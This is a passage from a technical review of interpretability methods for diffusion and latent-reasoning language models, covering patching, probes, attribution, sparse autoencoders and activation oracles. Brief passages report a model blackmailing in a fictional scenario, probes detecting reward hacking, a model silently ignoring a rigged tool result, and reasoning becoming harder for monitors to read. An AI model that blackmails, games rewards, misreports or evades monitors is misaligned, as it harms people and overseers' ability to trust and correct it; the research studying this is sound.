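A model can write a word again after it has been erased. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) removed sentences from the written reasoning of left-to-right models and found that the models often expressed the same idea later. They therefore kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the text. Statements of a plan were hard to remove, but removing them had a large effect, which a single deletion would have understated. On a canvas, the program may fill an erased slot with the same token one step later, so the record has to include whether the edit lasted.

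The edit may also be something the model would never write. Macar and colleagues tested sentences meant to discourage a model from blackmailing someone in a fictional scenario. Handwritten sentences and sentences from other contexts had little effect. Sentences with similar meanings that the model itself had produced at that point had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the blackmail.

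Edits of this kind are fairly easy to find with a diffusion model. Within a step, the program draws each slot's token separately, so a researcher can repeat the step many times from the same canvas and compare the runs that drew "slammed" with those that drew "closed". The verb varies by chance, so no one has to insert it by hand. This works only if the program samples at random and the model gives both verbs a reasonable probability.

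Edits to vectors are riskier because common methods often produce states outside the model's normal range, as Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) showed in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a model's normal states are pairs of numbers inside or on a circle of radius 1 centered at (0, 0). Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on the circle, but combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside it. This does no harm if the rest of the network ignores the difference. But the unusual state could also activate a part of the network that ordinary text never activates, and that part might happen to produce the predicted answer.

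Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, built such cases on purpose. They added hidden pathways to four language models and made sure none of the test prompts activated them, so the models' behavior on those prompts stayed the same. For every successful edit, they could then switch the pathways off and see whether the success depended on them.

On a test about pronouns, two standard measures of how far the edited state is from normal ones did worse than guessing at detecting the false successes (an AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46). Liu and Chen had more success by keeping neurons later in the network within the range seen in normal runs with the same output, and measuring how much of the edit's effect disappeared. This worked well when the hidden pathway pushed single neurons out of range, but was unreliable when only the combination of values was unusual.

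In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits relied on out-of-range neurons. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% for one type of edit on a grammar test. The researchers had optimized this edit to change the answer without using the directions that normally carry the information. The problem therefore seems rare for ordinary edits and more serious for edits optimized to change the answer, though the check can miss cases.

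Masked diffusion models have an advantage here because they are trained on canvases with any share of the tokens masked, so erasing a token leaves a fairly familiar state. In AUTR, by contrast, a slot of zeros is normal at the start but not at step 30, when the network has already used up much of the slot's allowance. In DiffusionGemma, erasing a token isn't enough, because the vector passed along with it may still contain the model's guess.

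### Evidence that arrives during writing

*The Answer Is Not the State* (Liao and Li, 2026) reports the most thorough test of this kind on a text canvas. Liao and Li gave diffusion models new evidence partway through an answer and tested what had to be erased before the models would use it.

The main experiment used 150 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from more than one article. Each question had four options, and the prompt mentioned one wrong option as a user's unverified belief. The canvas had a reserved area for evidence, 64 slots for reasoning and one slot for the letter of the answer. Three masked diffusion models (Dream, LLaDA and iLLaDA, a newer version of LLaDA) each wrote for 32 steps.

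The evidence area stayed blank until step 20, when the program inserted one of three texts. The correct evidence was the passage supporting the right answer. The corrupt evidence was the same passage with the wrong option in place of the right one. The third text was a notice that no verified passage was available, included so that every run received some text at step 20.

At step 24, the program did one of three things:

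- With no reset, it continued as usual.
- With an answer reset, it masked the answer slot and kept the reasoning.
- With a path reset, it masked both the answer and the reasoning.

After either reset, the model filled any blank reasoning slots first and then the answer. The evidence stayed on the canvas throughout. The table gives the share of right answers, averaged over the three models:

| | Correct evidence | Corrupt evidence | No evidence |
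|---|---|---|---|
| No reset | 41.3% | 41.3% | 41.3% |
| Answer reset | 55.6% | 37.1% | 42.0% |
| Path reset | 96.7% | 8.7% | 33.6% |

The first row doesn't vary because the models had always committed their answer before step 20, and these programs never reopen a slot on their own. Reopening the answer let the evidence have some effect, but most of the benefit came only when the program erased the reasoning too.

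A path reset also gives the model a second try at the whole problem, which could improve accuracy by itself. But in the runs without evidence, a path reset made the model 8.4 points less accurate than an answer reset did, so the second try doesn't explain the gain with correct evidence. Subtracting this change of −8.4 points from that gain gives a benefit of 49.6 points specific to the evidence.

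With the corrupt passage, the models chose the false answer in 90.0% of runs after a path reset, compared with 51.1% after an answer reset. This shows that the path reset doesn't simply favor right answers. Erasing the reasoning made the models follow whatever evidence was on the canvas, so it would be a dangerous repair wherever that evidence might be false.

### Moving reasoning between runs

Liao and Li also swapped the reasoning itself. This time the evidence arrived at step 2, so the models wrote most of their reasoning with it on the canvas. At step 24, they replaced one run's reasoning with that from another run on the same question, masked the answer, and had the model fill in the answer again.

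| Reasoning on the canvas | Right answers, correct evidence | Right answers, corrupt evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Written with the same evidence | 70.4% | 29.1% |
| Written with the opposite evidence | 54.0% | 48.2% |
| The opposite reasoning, shuffled | 86.2% | 23.8% |
| None (all masked) | 96.9% | 9.1% |

The reasoning taken from the opposite run shifted the answer towards that run's evidence in both columns. The shift was on average 28.3 points larger than with the same tokens in random order (32.2 in the first column and 24.4 in the second), so the words alone don't explain it.

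But 28.3 points probably overstates how much the content of the reasoning matters. With shuffled reasoning, the models followed the evidence more closely than with reasoning they had written under that same evidence (86.2% against 70.4%). Shuffling may have partly removed the reasoning's influence, much as erasing it would. Liao and Li acknowledge that shuffling also makes the text less fluent. Comparing the two fluent versions avoids this problem and gives an average effect of 17.8 points.

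The experiments don't show which part of the reasoning holds the decision. It could be an argument that leads to the answer, or just a sentence that names it. One could test this by removing every mention of the answer from the reasoning and leaving the argument in place.

### A blank slot and a settled answer

With correct evidence, the models returned to the option they had chosen before in 71.8% of runs after an answer reset, compared with 43.3% after a path reset. The reasoning retained after an answer reset had largely determined the answer, but someone inspecting the canvas just after the reset would see an empty answer slot and might conclude that the model was still undecided.

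An earlier experiment with arithmetic problems examined slots the program had never filled. When Dream's answer slot was still open, adding correct evidence raised accuracy by 33.7 points compared with adding none. In LLaDA, it lowered accuracy by 11.9 points, though this figure covers only 42 cases. An open slot therefore didn't guarantee that the model would use new information.

A mask in a slot shows only that the program hasn't committed a token there. An inspector should also record which answer the network currently predicts for the slot and how much that prediction changes when the evidence changes.

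The effect depends on the model and the task. On 100 further questions, the models had to write a short answer instead of choosing a letter. With correct evidence, the share of exact matches was:

| | No reset | Answer reset | Path reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dream | 13% | 65% | 66% |
| LLaDA | 0% | 8% | 54% |
| iLLaDA | 1% | 4% | 67% |

Dream used the new evidence as soon as its answer slot was open, and erasing its reasoning added almost nothing. In this version, the evidence area had contained a notice until step 20 that no passage was available. Perhaps LLaDA and iLLaDA wrote in their reasoning that they couldn't answer, and then followed it. The program also filled slots in order of confidence after a reset, without finishing the reasoning first. Either change could have affected the models differently, so we can't tell from Dream's result which difference matters.

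Random sampling also weakened the effect. The main experiments always chose the most probable token. On a smaller set of 50 questions, the benefit specific to the evidence was about 60 points for Dream and LLaDA with that method, but 13.8 points with ordinary random sampling, averaged over five seeds.

A path reset can also destroy useful work. When correct evidence arrived at step 2 of an arithmetic problem, Dream got 64% right after an answer reset and 38% after a path reset. For the short answers, restarting with the evidence in the prompt worked about as well as a path reset (57% against 54% in LLaDA), so the method is more useful for testing than for repairing.

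### Influential tokens and a sufficient repair

If a few tokens held the old decision in place, the program could erase those and keep the rest. To look for them, Liao and Li masked the answer, then masked each reasoning token in turn and measured how much the probability of the old answer changed. They reset the tokens with the largest effects, along with the answer, in Dream and LLaDA on the 50 questions:

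| Reasoning tokens reset | Right answers, correct evidence |
|---|---|
| None | 46% |
| Top 16 | 49% |
| Top 32 | 66% |
| Top 48 | 70% |
| All 64 | 99% |

The ranking contained useful information, because resetting 32 tokens at random gave an accuracy of only 46% to 51%. But even with three-quarters of the reasoning removed, accuracy was far below the 99% for a full reset.

Redundancy may be the reason. If the reasoning names the old answer twice, masking only one mention has little effect because the other remains. Both mentions would then rank low, although together they could determine the answer. A method that removes tokens one at a time can't find such pairs, so a heatmap of influential tokens may leave out much of what keeps a decision from changing.

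Liao and Li also tried a ranking in the opposite direction, scoring each reasoning token by how much its own probability changed when they masked the answer. The top quarter of tokens accounted for 97.3% of the measured effect, yet resetting them worked no better than resetting random ones, so a token can depend strongly on the answer without influencing it much.

### Patching models that reason in vectors

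Some models reason in vectors instead of written text. *CODI* (2025) introduced a way to train a language model to produce six vectors in a row before it answers. The same model also learns to reason in words. Training brings its hidden state just before the answer, when it reasons in vectors, close to its hidden state at the same point when it reasons in words. As in AUTR, interpreting these vectors requires a readout.

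To test whether a model uses what a readout finds, researchers use activation patching, which copies an internal state from one run into another. Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) applied it to a CODI model with about one billion parameters in *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?* In one of their problems, a team has 3 members and recruits 5 more, and then each member recruits 2 people. The steps are 3 + 5 = 8, 8 × 2 = 16 and 8 + 16 = 24. The logit lens showed the 8 at the third vector and the 16 at the fifth, and the same pattern appeared across 1,000 problems. The intermediate values were clearly readable even when the model's answer was wrong, so the readout alone couldn't show that the model used them.

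They then replaced the third or fifth vector with an average taken from other problems. Accuracy stayed the same when those problems had the same intermediate value as the original problem, and fell when they had a different one. This is a good control because both replacements come from other problems and differ mainly in the number they should contain.

The researchers also predicted the new answer. Replacing the vector for 16 with one for 20, for example, should change the answer from 24 to 28. The model gave the predicted answer much more often than after a random replacement, though only in a minority of cases. The prompt still contained the original numbers, and the model can partly work out the result from those. When the researchers blurred the numbers in the prompt, accuracy fell to almost zero. Supplying the original vectors raised it to about 20%, compared with 55% normally.

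The evidence that reasoning in vectors improves the model's math is mixed. Cywinski and colleagues measured a gain of 4.88 points over answering directly, while *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) found a loss of 2.4 points in a similar comparison. The patching results don't depend on a gain, because a model can use a stored value even if it could answer without it.

In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) found a clearer separation between what is readable and what has an effect. They trained a small three-layer CODI model on arithmetic that keeps only the remainder after division by 50. Given 6, 9 and 4, the model must compute 6 × 9 + 1 = 55, which leaves 5, and then 5 × 4 + 1 = 21. Both the logit lens and probes (simple classifiers trained to predict the intermediate value from the hidden state) could read that value, here the 5, at all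 six vectors.

They paired problems that ended in the same number but had different intermediate values, and copied the state at one position from the second problem into the first. The answer changed to that of the second problem in this share of cases:

| Position of the swap | Answer follows the swap |
|---|---|
| Marker before the first vector | 90.1% |
| First vector | 80.1% |
| Second vector | 71.5% |
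| Fifth vector | 0.5% |
| Sixth vector | 0% |

One could still read the value from the fifth vector, but changing it there had almost no effect. By that point the earlier vectors also contained the value, and the model could take it from them.

The model could still use a late copy when it had no other. In another test, Liang and Pan blocked attention from the answer position to all the vectors and the markers around them, and accuracy fell to 3.8%. Accuracy was 47% when they left only the fifth vector available and 94% when they left only the third. Without this test, the swap would have suggested that the late vectors contain nothing usable, though blocking alone would have exaggerated how much the model normally relies on them.

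The pattern also changed on problems with four or more calculations, where usually only the last one or two intermediate values were readable. Someone who studied only the short problems would wrongly conclude that the model works through every step in its vectors.

*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports that shifting such vectors along directions found with probes improved a model's reasoning without retraining. This shows that the directions affect behavior, but given Liu and Chen's results, the improvement doesn't prove that the model normally uses them.

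### A proposed test of AUTR's length-first claim

Nobody appears to have run such tests on AUTR, so this design is a proposal. Based on one attention plot, Shah and colleagues suggested that AUTR sets a sentence's length over about 15 steps and then fills in the words. If so, the model's state after step 15 should determine the length, and copying that state into another run should make that run produce a sentence of the same length.

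Take two latent vectors, one that gives a sentence of 10 tokens and one that gives a sentence of 25. Run both for 15 steps, then copy parts of the long run's state into the short run and let it continue to step 40. There are three versions:

1. Copy the canvas, along with each slot's remaining allowance. Without the matching allowances, a slot could receive more writing in total than the gate permits.
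2. Copy the hidden state, along with the LSTM's internal memory.
3. Copy all of these, so that only the latent vector still comes from the short run.

The latent vector has to stay in place because it seems to carry information about length, and the network uses it at every step. Copying it too would reproduce the long sentence. The test measures how far the length moves towards that of the long sentence. If the short sentence has 10 tokens, the long one 25 and the result 22, the length has moved 12 of the 15 tokens, or 80% of the way.

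| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The canvas alone moves the length | The canvas contains the length by step 15, as the attention plot suggests |
| The hidden state alone moves it | The network has the length by step 15 but stores it outside the canvas |
| Each alone moves it | Either part can change the length, so it isn't stored in only one place |
| Only both together move it | The length depends on the two parts agreeing, or each part can make up for a change in the other |
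| Not even both together move it | The latent vector still controls the length, and the first 15 steps haven't settled it |

The readout also uses the latent vector, so the last result would need one more check. Reading the final canvas with the long run's latent vector instead would show whether the short length came from the last 25 steps or only from the readout.

If the length does move, the next step is to check whether the long sentence's words move with it. The length-first claim predicts that most of them don't. If most of them do, the state after step 15 contains the whole sentence, and length has no special place in it. Repeating the swap after steps 5, 10, 20 and 25 would test the timing. If the length already moves fully at step 5, the model sets it much earlier than the plot suggests.

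All three swaps create combinations that never occur when AUTR runs normally, so the test needs a control for disruption. The control swaps in the same parts from a different 10-token sentence, which should leave the length at about 10. If it often gives 15 or 20 tokens, a move towards 25 in the main test is weak evidence, because disruption alone could lengthen the sentence. Choosing pairs of sentences with similar latent vectors but different lengths would make the combinations less unusual. To check the code, a run's own state can be copied back into it, which should reproduce the sentence exactly.

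The test should use many pairs and run in both directions, because a damaged state might tend to produce long sentences regardless of the donor. With 1,000 pairs, two directions, three swaps and five points in time, the test requires 30,000 runs. These would take about half an hour on a trained copy of the model, at 0.06 seconds each.

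## How other interpretability methods compare

Researchers have many other ways to study how a language model produced a piece of text. One way to compare them is to look at what a researcher can learn from each about why a model wrote a closing quotation mark.

AUTR may have closed the quotation mark between steps 32 and 40 because the network kept track of the open mark, or because the latent vector (in other models, the prompt) favored dialogue from the start, which led to both marks. A good method should help tell these two explanations apart. None of the studies below examined this case, so what follows about the quotation mark is inferred from how each method works.

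### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that predicts one property of a text from a model's hidden state. To look for a record of open quotation marks, a researcher collects hidden states from thousands of sentences, labels each one "open" or "not open", and trains the probe to predict the label. A linear probe, the most common kind, multiplies the hidden state h by learned weights w, adds a constant b, and turns the result into a probability:

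p(open) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

With h = (2, −1), w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1, the sum is 1.5 and the probability is 0.82.

Probes need so little calculation that developers can run them while the model works. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect, in real time, when a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored. Probes also perform well compared with more complex tools. In *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained language models to answer questions about hidden states, but found that extra training on specific tasks never made them outperform simple linear probes. A probe is a sensible first choice for a single, well-defined question with labeled examples.

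Some information is hard for a probe to find. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) cites a test on a model that had learned facts about invented people. Linear probes on the hidden states for a person's name identified the right fact only 25% of the time. The fact may have been missing from those states, or present in a form that a linear probe can't read.

The opposite error, in which a probe finds information that the model doesn't use, is more common. In Liang and Pan's arithmetic model, probes could read the intermediate value from the sixth vector, but replacing that vector never changed the answer.

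A probe could show that the hidden state at step 32 distinguishes open quotations from closed ones. But sentences with an open quotation mark are nearly always dialogue, so the probe may only have learned to recognize dialogue. Testing it on the last word of "'Yes,' she said, and left", where the speech is over, would help show which it had learned. In AUTR, a researcher could also train a probe on the latent vector alone. If this probe accurately predicted the closing mark before the network had written anything, the result would support the explanation that dialogue was likely from the start.

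### Input attribution

An attribution method gives each part of the input a score for its contribution to an output. A widely used one, integrated gradients, starts from a blank input x⁰, such as embeddings filled with zeros, and moves in a straight line to the real input x. Along the way it measures how fast the output f changes with each part of the input:

A_i = (x_i − x⁰_i) × (average of ∂f/∂x_i along the line)

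Suppose f is the product of two inputs, with values 2 and 3, and the blank input is (0, 0). Each input gets a score of 3. The scores add up to the output, 6, a property called completeness.

Attribution scores for a text generator depend on what the researcher asks. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) proposes stating five things with every set of scores: the quantity to explain, what stays fixed, which output it concerns, how the model generates text, and which inputs can receive a score.

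Nguyen applied integrated gradients to a left-to-right model's answers to 120 factual questions. When every earlier token could receive a score, formatting markers got 36% of the total, the tokens the model had already written got 29%, the question got 25%, and the system prompt got 10%. Much of the markers' share went to the opening marker, which acts as an attention sink. These scores might make the question seem unimportant. When only the prompt could receive scores, about half of the five highest-scoring prompt tokens changed.

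If earlier tokens can receive scores, the opening quotation mark will probably get a high score for the closing one. If only the prompt can receive scores, a request for a story with dialogue may get the score instead. Both explanations can be correct, and the scores alone don't show which is better.

Diffusion models add another choice, because a researcher can explain a single intermediate state or ask which step settled the final text. State-level attribution takes the canvas at, say, step 7 and scores the prompt and the earlier canvases for their influence on it. Denoising-stage attribution scores the steps themselves. It disturbs one step, lets the model finish, and measures how much less probable the original text y becomes for the prompt x:

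importance of step t = log p(y | x) − log p(y | x, with step t disturbed)

Nguyen defines this measure but doesn't test it. An invented example shows how it could differ from a record of commits. The opening mark appears at step 2 and the closing mark at step 7. The closing mark still appears in 98 of 100 runs when a researcher redraws the random tokens of step 7, but in only 40 of 100 when the researcher redraws those of step 2. Step 2 therefore did more to determine the closing mark, even though the program committed it at step 7. If the mark appeared in nearly every run whichever step the researcher redrew, the prompt may have determined it, or the steps may be able to compensate for one another.

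Attribution scores are also sensitive to seemingly minor choices. Explaining a token's probability instead of its log-probability doesn't affect which token is most likely, but in Nguyen's test the two options produced rankings of prompt tokens with a correlation of only 0.47.

Completeness can also fail. The model in this test sends each token through a few of its many "expert" subnetworks, and the choice of experts can switch abruptly along the line from the blank input to the real one. With 200 points on the line, the sum of the scores typically differed from the true change in output by 47%. Holding the choice of experts fixed reduced the error to 17%. In the instruction-trained version of Steerling-8B, a diffusion model described below, the error fell to 13% with 2,048 points.

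Scores that don't add up can still rank tokens usefully. Removing tokens in order of their scores did better than removing them in random order for 91% of the outputs Nguyen tested. Such a removal test is a better way to judge an attribution than its completeness.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only what the researcher thought to label. A sparse autoencoder looks for patterns without labels. It is a second network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary:

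h ≈ b + a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + …

Here the d's are the features and the a's are their activations, nearly all of which are zero. Training makes the sum match the hidden state as closely as possible. Researchers then work out what a feature represents from the texts in which it is active.

Zhou and colleagues trained such autoencoders on four diffusion language models, with dictionaries of 12,000 to 16,000 features and at most 32 active at a time. To find features for topic, sentiment and style, they compared sports news with business news, positive film reviews with negative ones, and formal text with informal text. They kept the features whose activations differed most between the two groups in each pair, then tracked them while the models wrote.

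In MDLM, the topic features reached half their total growth after 22 steps, or 2% of the run, while the sentiment features took 232 steps, or 23%. Most of the canvas is probably still masked after 2% of the run, so someone reading only the tokens would learn little about the topic.

In MDLM, topic features grew before sentiment features, but this order is not a general rule for diffusion models. In LLaDA, about 72% of the growth in sentiment features came in the first eighth of the run, compared with 27% to 35% for topic and style. In Dream, all the growth came in the last quarter.

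Zhou and colleagues say that an attribute "commits" at these points, but the topic could still change after a feature has reached half of its growth. They also kept only texts that a classifier confidently assigned to a category, so their results leave out runs that ended without a clear topic. Their steering experiments are better evidence that timing matters. Pushing the features mainly during the steps when they normally grow gave a better balance between control and text quality than pushing equally hard at every step.

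To study the quotation mark, a researcher could look for a feature that is active inside quotations. If the feature became active before either mark was on the canvas, that would fit the explanation that dialogue was likely from the start. The researcher could then test this by suppressing the feature and checking whether both marks disappeared.

The main weakness is that the researcher studies an approximation of the network. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* points out that a feature can help reconstruct a hidden state without being something the model uses. Results also don't transfer easily from one model to another. MDLM and SEDD have the same architecture and training data, but their features were nearly unrelated, with an average similarity of 0.08 on a scale where 1 means identical.

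Some researchers think the approximation is unnecessary. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that most of a network's neurons are understandable and that researchers can study them directly. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested neurons as detectors of harmful text. The neurons needed no training and generally did better than keyword search, though usually not as well as classifiers trained on labeled examples.

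### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is a diagram in which each point is a feature or an output, and each arrow estimates how much a feature contributed to another feature or to the output. If a feature for "inside a quotation" has an activation of 3, and each unit of activation raises the closing quotation mark's score by 0.5, the arrow between them has a weight of 1.5.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers used this method to study how Claude Haiku 3.5 completed a rhyming couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The main finding was that the model was already considering "rabbit" as a rhyme by the end of the first line, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) recounts. A visible draft couldn't have shown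 this, because a left-to-right model has written none of the second line at that point. A canvas model might show "rabbit" early in the last slot, but it could also hold the plan in hidden states that don't affect the visible tokens until later.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used attribution graphs to study a case of misreporting. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. In the graph, features for "ends in 91" were active while the model was still processing the problem, and they outweighed an "ends in 92" feature at the tool's result. The model had apparently computed the answer before the tool returned its result, and relied on its own answer.

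An attribution graph comes closer than the methods above to separating the two explanations of the quotation mark, because it can include both. One arrow might lead to the closing mark from a feature for the open mark, and another from a feature for dialogue in general. Comparing the arrows' weights gives an estimate of which feature mattered more.

But the graph can include only what its features represent, so it omits any route that depends on a missing feature. The weights are also estimates based on small changes. In the example above, removing the "inside a quotation" feature should lower the closing mark's score by 1.5, but the drop may be smaller if another part of the network compensates, so a researcher still has to remove the feature and measure the result. For a diffusion model, one graph would cover only a single step, because the program draws random tokens between steps and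 gradients don't pass through those draws.

### Descriptions in sentences

Features and arrows take expertise to interpret, but other tools turn hidden states into ordinary sentences. Patchscopes (2024), one of the simplest, takes a hidden state from one text, inserts it in place of a token in a new prompt, such as the question mark in "This text is about ?", and lets the unmodified model continue.

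Karvonen and colleagues trained models for this task and called them activation oracles. The researcher writes a question with placeholder tokens in front of it, and the program adds the hidden state v to the oracle's own state h at each placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

The formula scales v to the length of h, so the oracle receives the direction of v but not its length. That would be a drawback on AUTR's canvas, where a slot with little writing holds a short vector and, after scaling, could look the same as a full one.

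Training used about a million examples, in which the oracle answered questions about a model's instructions, classified texts, or predicted the words before or after a passage. It took 10 hours on one graphics processor for a model with 8 billion parameters, and 90 hours on a newer type of processor for a model with 70 billion.

One test used 20 models trained to give hints about a secret word without writing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the models' internal states. In a test of facts about invented people, open models scored about 5% without oracle training and about 14% with it.

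An oracle that is right 21% of the time is usually wrong, and nothing in its answers shows which ones are correct. Karvonen and colleagues note that they didn't train it to express doubt, so it often answers even when it has little evidence.

Bauer and colleagues suggest asking an oracle the same question several times. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When they drew ten answers and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed, 94.3% were right, but only 19.4% of the cases remained. By these figures, the filter also discards about three in five of the right answers. Agreement doesn't protect against a consistent bias. Some oracles answered "no" to almost every yes-or-no question, so their ten answers would agree even when they were wrong.

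A correct answer may also reveal less than it seems to, because an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from the hidden state and base its answer on that text. If asked why the model is about to close a quotation, the oracle might detect an earlier opening mark and give the usual punctuation rule, as someone could by reading the canvas.

Natural language autoencoders, from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, don't need questions with known answers. They consist of two language models. One describes a hidden state in words, and the other tries to rebuild the hidden state from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions z that keep the error small:

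error = ‖h − rebuilt(z)‖²

The finished systems accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the hidden states, so the descriptions still leave out a good deal.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the method to repeat the rhyme study on Claude Opus 4.6. The description of the model's hidden state at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, rebuilt a hidden state from each version, and added the difference between the two to the model's own state. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though the edit worked only about half the time.

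The edit might simply have made the word "mouse" more likely, whatever the model had planned. Another experiment avoided this problem by using an edit that named no number. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model nearly always gave an even number. When the researchers changed the description to say that even numbers were penalized, the model gave odd numbers more often.

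These experiments are good evidence that the descriptions contain information the model uses, but they don't show that any particular sentence in a description is true. The descriptions often include invented details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training, even as the descriptions became more informative, because training rewards accurate reconstruction of the hidden state rather than truth, and a false claim on the right theme can still help with reconstruction.

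Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than specific details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared in the descriptions of several neighboring tokens. But they could check only claims about the text the model had read. For example, a reader can verify from the text that a quotation mark is open, but not that the model is about to close it because the speaker has finished, even though both claims sound equally convincing.

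Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that it has become more urgent for Anthropic to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect hidden states directly, because models may do more of their thinking without writing it down.

The closest test on a diffusion model is in image generation. Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, trained oracles to answer questions about a finished picture from hidden states at steps 6, 13 and 21 of 28. At all three steps, the oracles did better than a larger model that answered the same questions from the picture decoded at that step. The oracles did poorly when given no hidden states or hidden states from other pictures, so they weren't answering from the questions alone.

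A readable draft can therefore show less than the hidden states contain, especially early in the run. But the oracle learned to predict the finished picture, so, like the tuned lens, it may infer details that the image model had not yet computed. Engels and colleagues mention activation oracles and natural language autoencoders as options for text diffusion models that the logit lens can no longer make readable.

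### The finished text and written reasoning

The easiest method is to read what the model wrote, including any reasoning before the answer. Developers often use another language model, called a monitor, to do this. To test how well a monitor works, researchers might add a hint to a prompt, see whether it changes the answer, and check whether the monitor can detect the hint's influence from the response.

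Engels and colleagues ran a published set of such tests on DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 and found the two models similarly monitorable. A monitor's score is the share of real cases it catches multiplied by the share of other cases it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores 0.

The responses in these tests ran over many canvases, which DiffusionGemma writes from left to right, so much of its reasoning had to pass through finished text, as in an ordinary language model. The result is weaker evidence about reasoning inside a single canvas, where the model can revise everything at once. A step in the reasoning can disappear there, as when DiffusionGemma replaced a 3 with "Gold" in a number sequence. Repeating the tests with answers short enough for one canvas would show whether the similarity holds.

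The comparison also left out five sets of tests because at least one model reacted too little to the change in the prompt, and it left out the only set designed to catch misbehavior because DiffusionGemma never misbehaved. So the results don't show whether a monitor would notice misbehavior in DiffusionGemma as easily as in Gemma 4. DiffusionGemma wrote less reasoning than Gemma 4 in every test. Longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor, so this difference should have lowered DiffusionGemma's score and doesn't explain why the two models scored similarly.

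Written reasoning may become less informative as models improve. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also notes that, according to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Reading a model's written reasoning or later explanations is of little use for learning whether it tracks an open quotation mark. Models rarely write out reasoning about punctuation, and a model asked afterwards why it closed a quotation would probably cite the rule that quotations must be closed. That explanation would be plausible whether or not the network had kept track of the open mark.

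### Models built to be interpretable

All the methods so far try to explain a model that nobody designed to be explained. Guide Labs took the opposite approach with Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model presented in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Between the transformer and the output layer, the company added a module that splits the hidden state into parts for known concepts and a remainder. The output layer only multiplies and adds, so the score of any token y splits exactly in the same way:

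score(y) = contributions of the known concepts + contribution of the remainder

If a closing quotation mark has a score of 5.0, a dialogue concept might contribute 3.1, a punctuation concept 1.2 and the remainder 0.7. A researcher could then turn down the dialogue concept and see whether the model still closes the quotation.

To train the module, Guide Labs compiled a list of more than 33,000 concepts and used an automatic annotator to label over a trillion tokens. The module makes up 4% of the model's parameters. Steerling-8B's average benchmark results are within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models, which were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The loss in performance is therefore fairly small, though the differences in training make it hard to measure exactly.

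Steerling-8B also avoids a problem with attribution. Like other masked diffusion models, it is trained on masked text, so masking a token to measure its effect doesn't produce an unfamiliar input.

But the exact split covers only the last stage of the computation. A high contribution from the dialogue concept would explain the closing mark's score but not why the concept was active, which might be because of the open mark, the prompt, or both. The concept is activated inside the transformer, so researchers need the other methods to trace the cause. A concept's label may also fit poorly, and the remainder has no label. The method applies only to models built this way, so it can't explain what DiffusionGemma or AUTR wrote.

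### Choosing a method

If a researcher already has a yes-or-no question and labeled examples, a probe takes little compute and is hard to outperform. If it isn't clear what to look for, sparse features or descriptions written in sentences can suggest ideas. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used descriptions this way when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker, so the researchers looked for faulty training examples and found English prompts paired with answers in other languages.

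For the quotation mark on a canvas, a practical first step is to take snapshots from many runs and count how often the opening mark settles first. A probe can then test whether the latent vector or the prompt already predicts the closing mark. The decisive test is to remove the opening mark partway through a run, keep it from returning, and count how often the model still writes the closing mark. A graph or an oracle is worth the extra work only if these steps leave the answer unclear.

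| Method | What it shows | Training needed | Causal? | Cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canvas snapshots | The unfinished text and the order in which it settled | None for most readouts | No | Very low | Taking order for cause |
| Write attention | How much of each slot a step replaced | None | Yes for the slot's contents, no for the choice of word | Very low | Taking cumulative attention for what a slot contains |
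| Read attention | Which positions a calculation drew on | None | No, unless a researcher changes the weights | Low, but the records are large | Taking a large weight for a large influence |
| Probe | Whether a hidden state predicts a chosen property | A small classifier and labels | No | Low | Finding information the model doesn't use |
| Input attribution | The contribution of each token, or of each step | None | An estimate, which removal can test | Up to thousands of runs per output | Answering a different question from the one asked |
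| Sparse autoencoder | Features active at each position and step | A large dictionary for each layer studied | Only after changing a feature | High at first, then low | Taking a feature for part of the model's own mechanism |
| Attribution graph | Routes from features to one output | Uses trained features | An estimate, which removal can test | High for each output | Missing a route that no feature covers |
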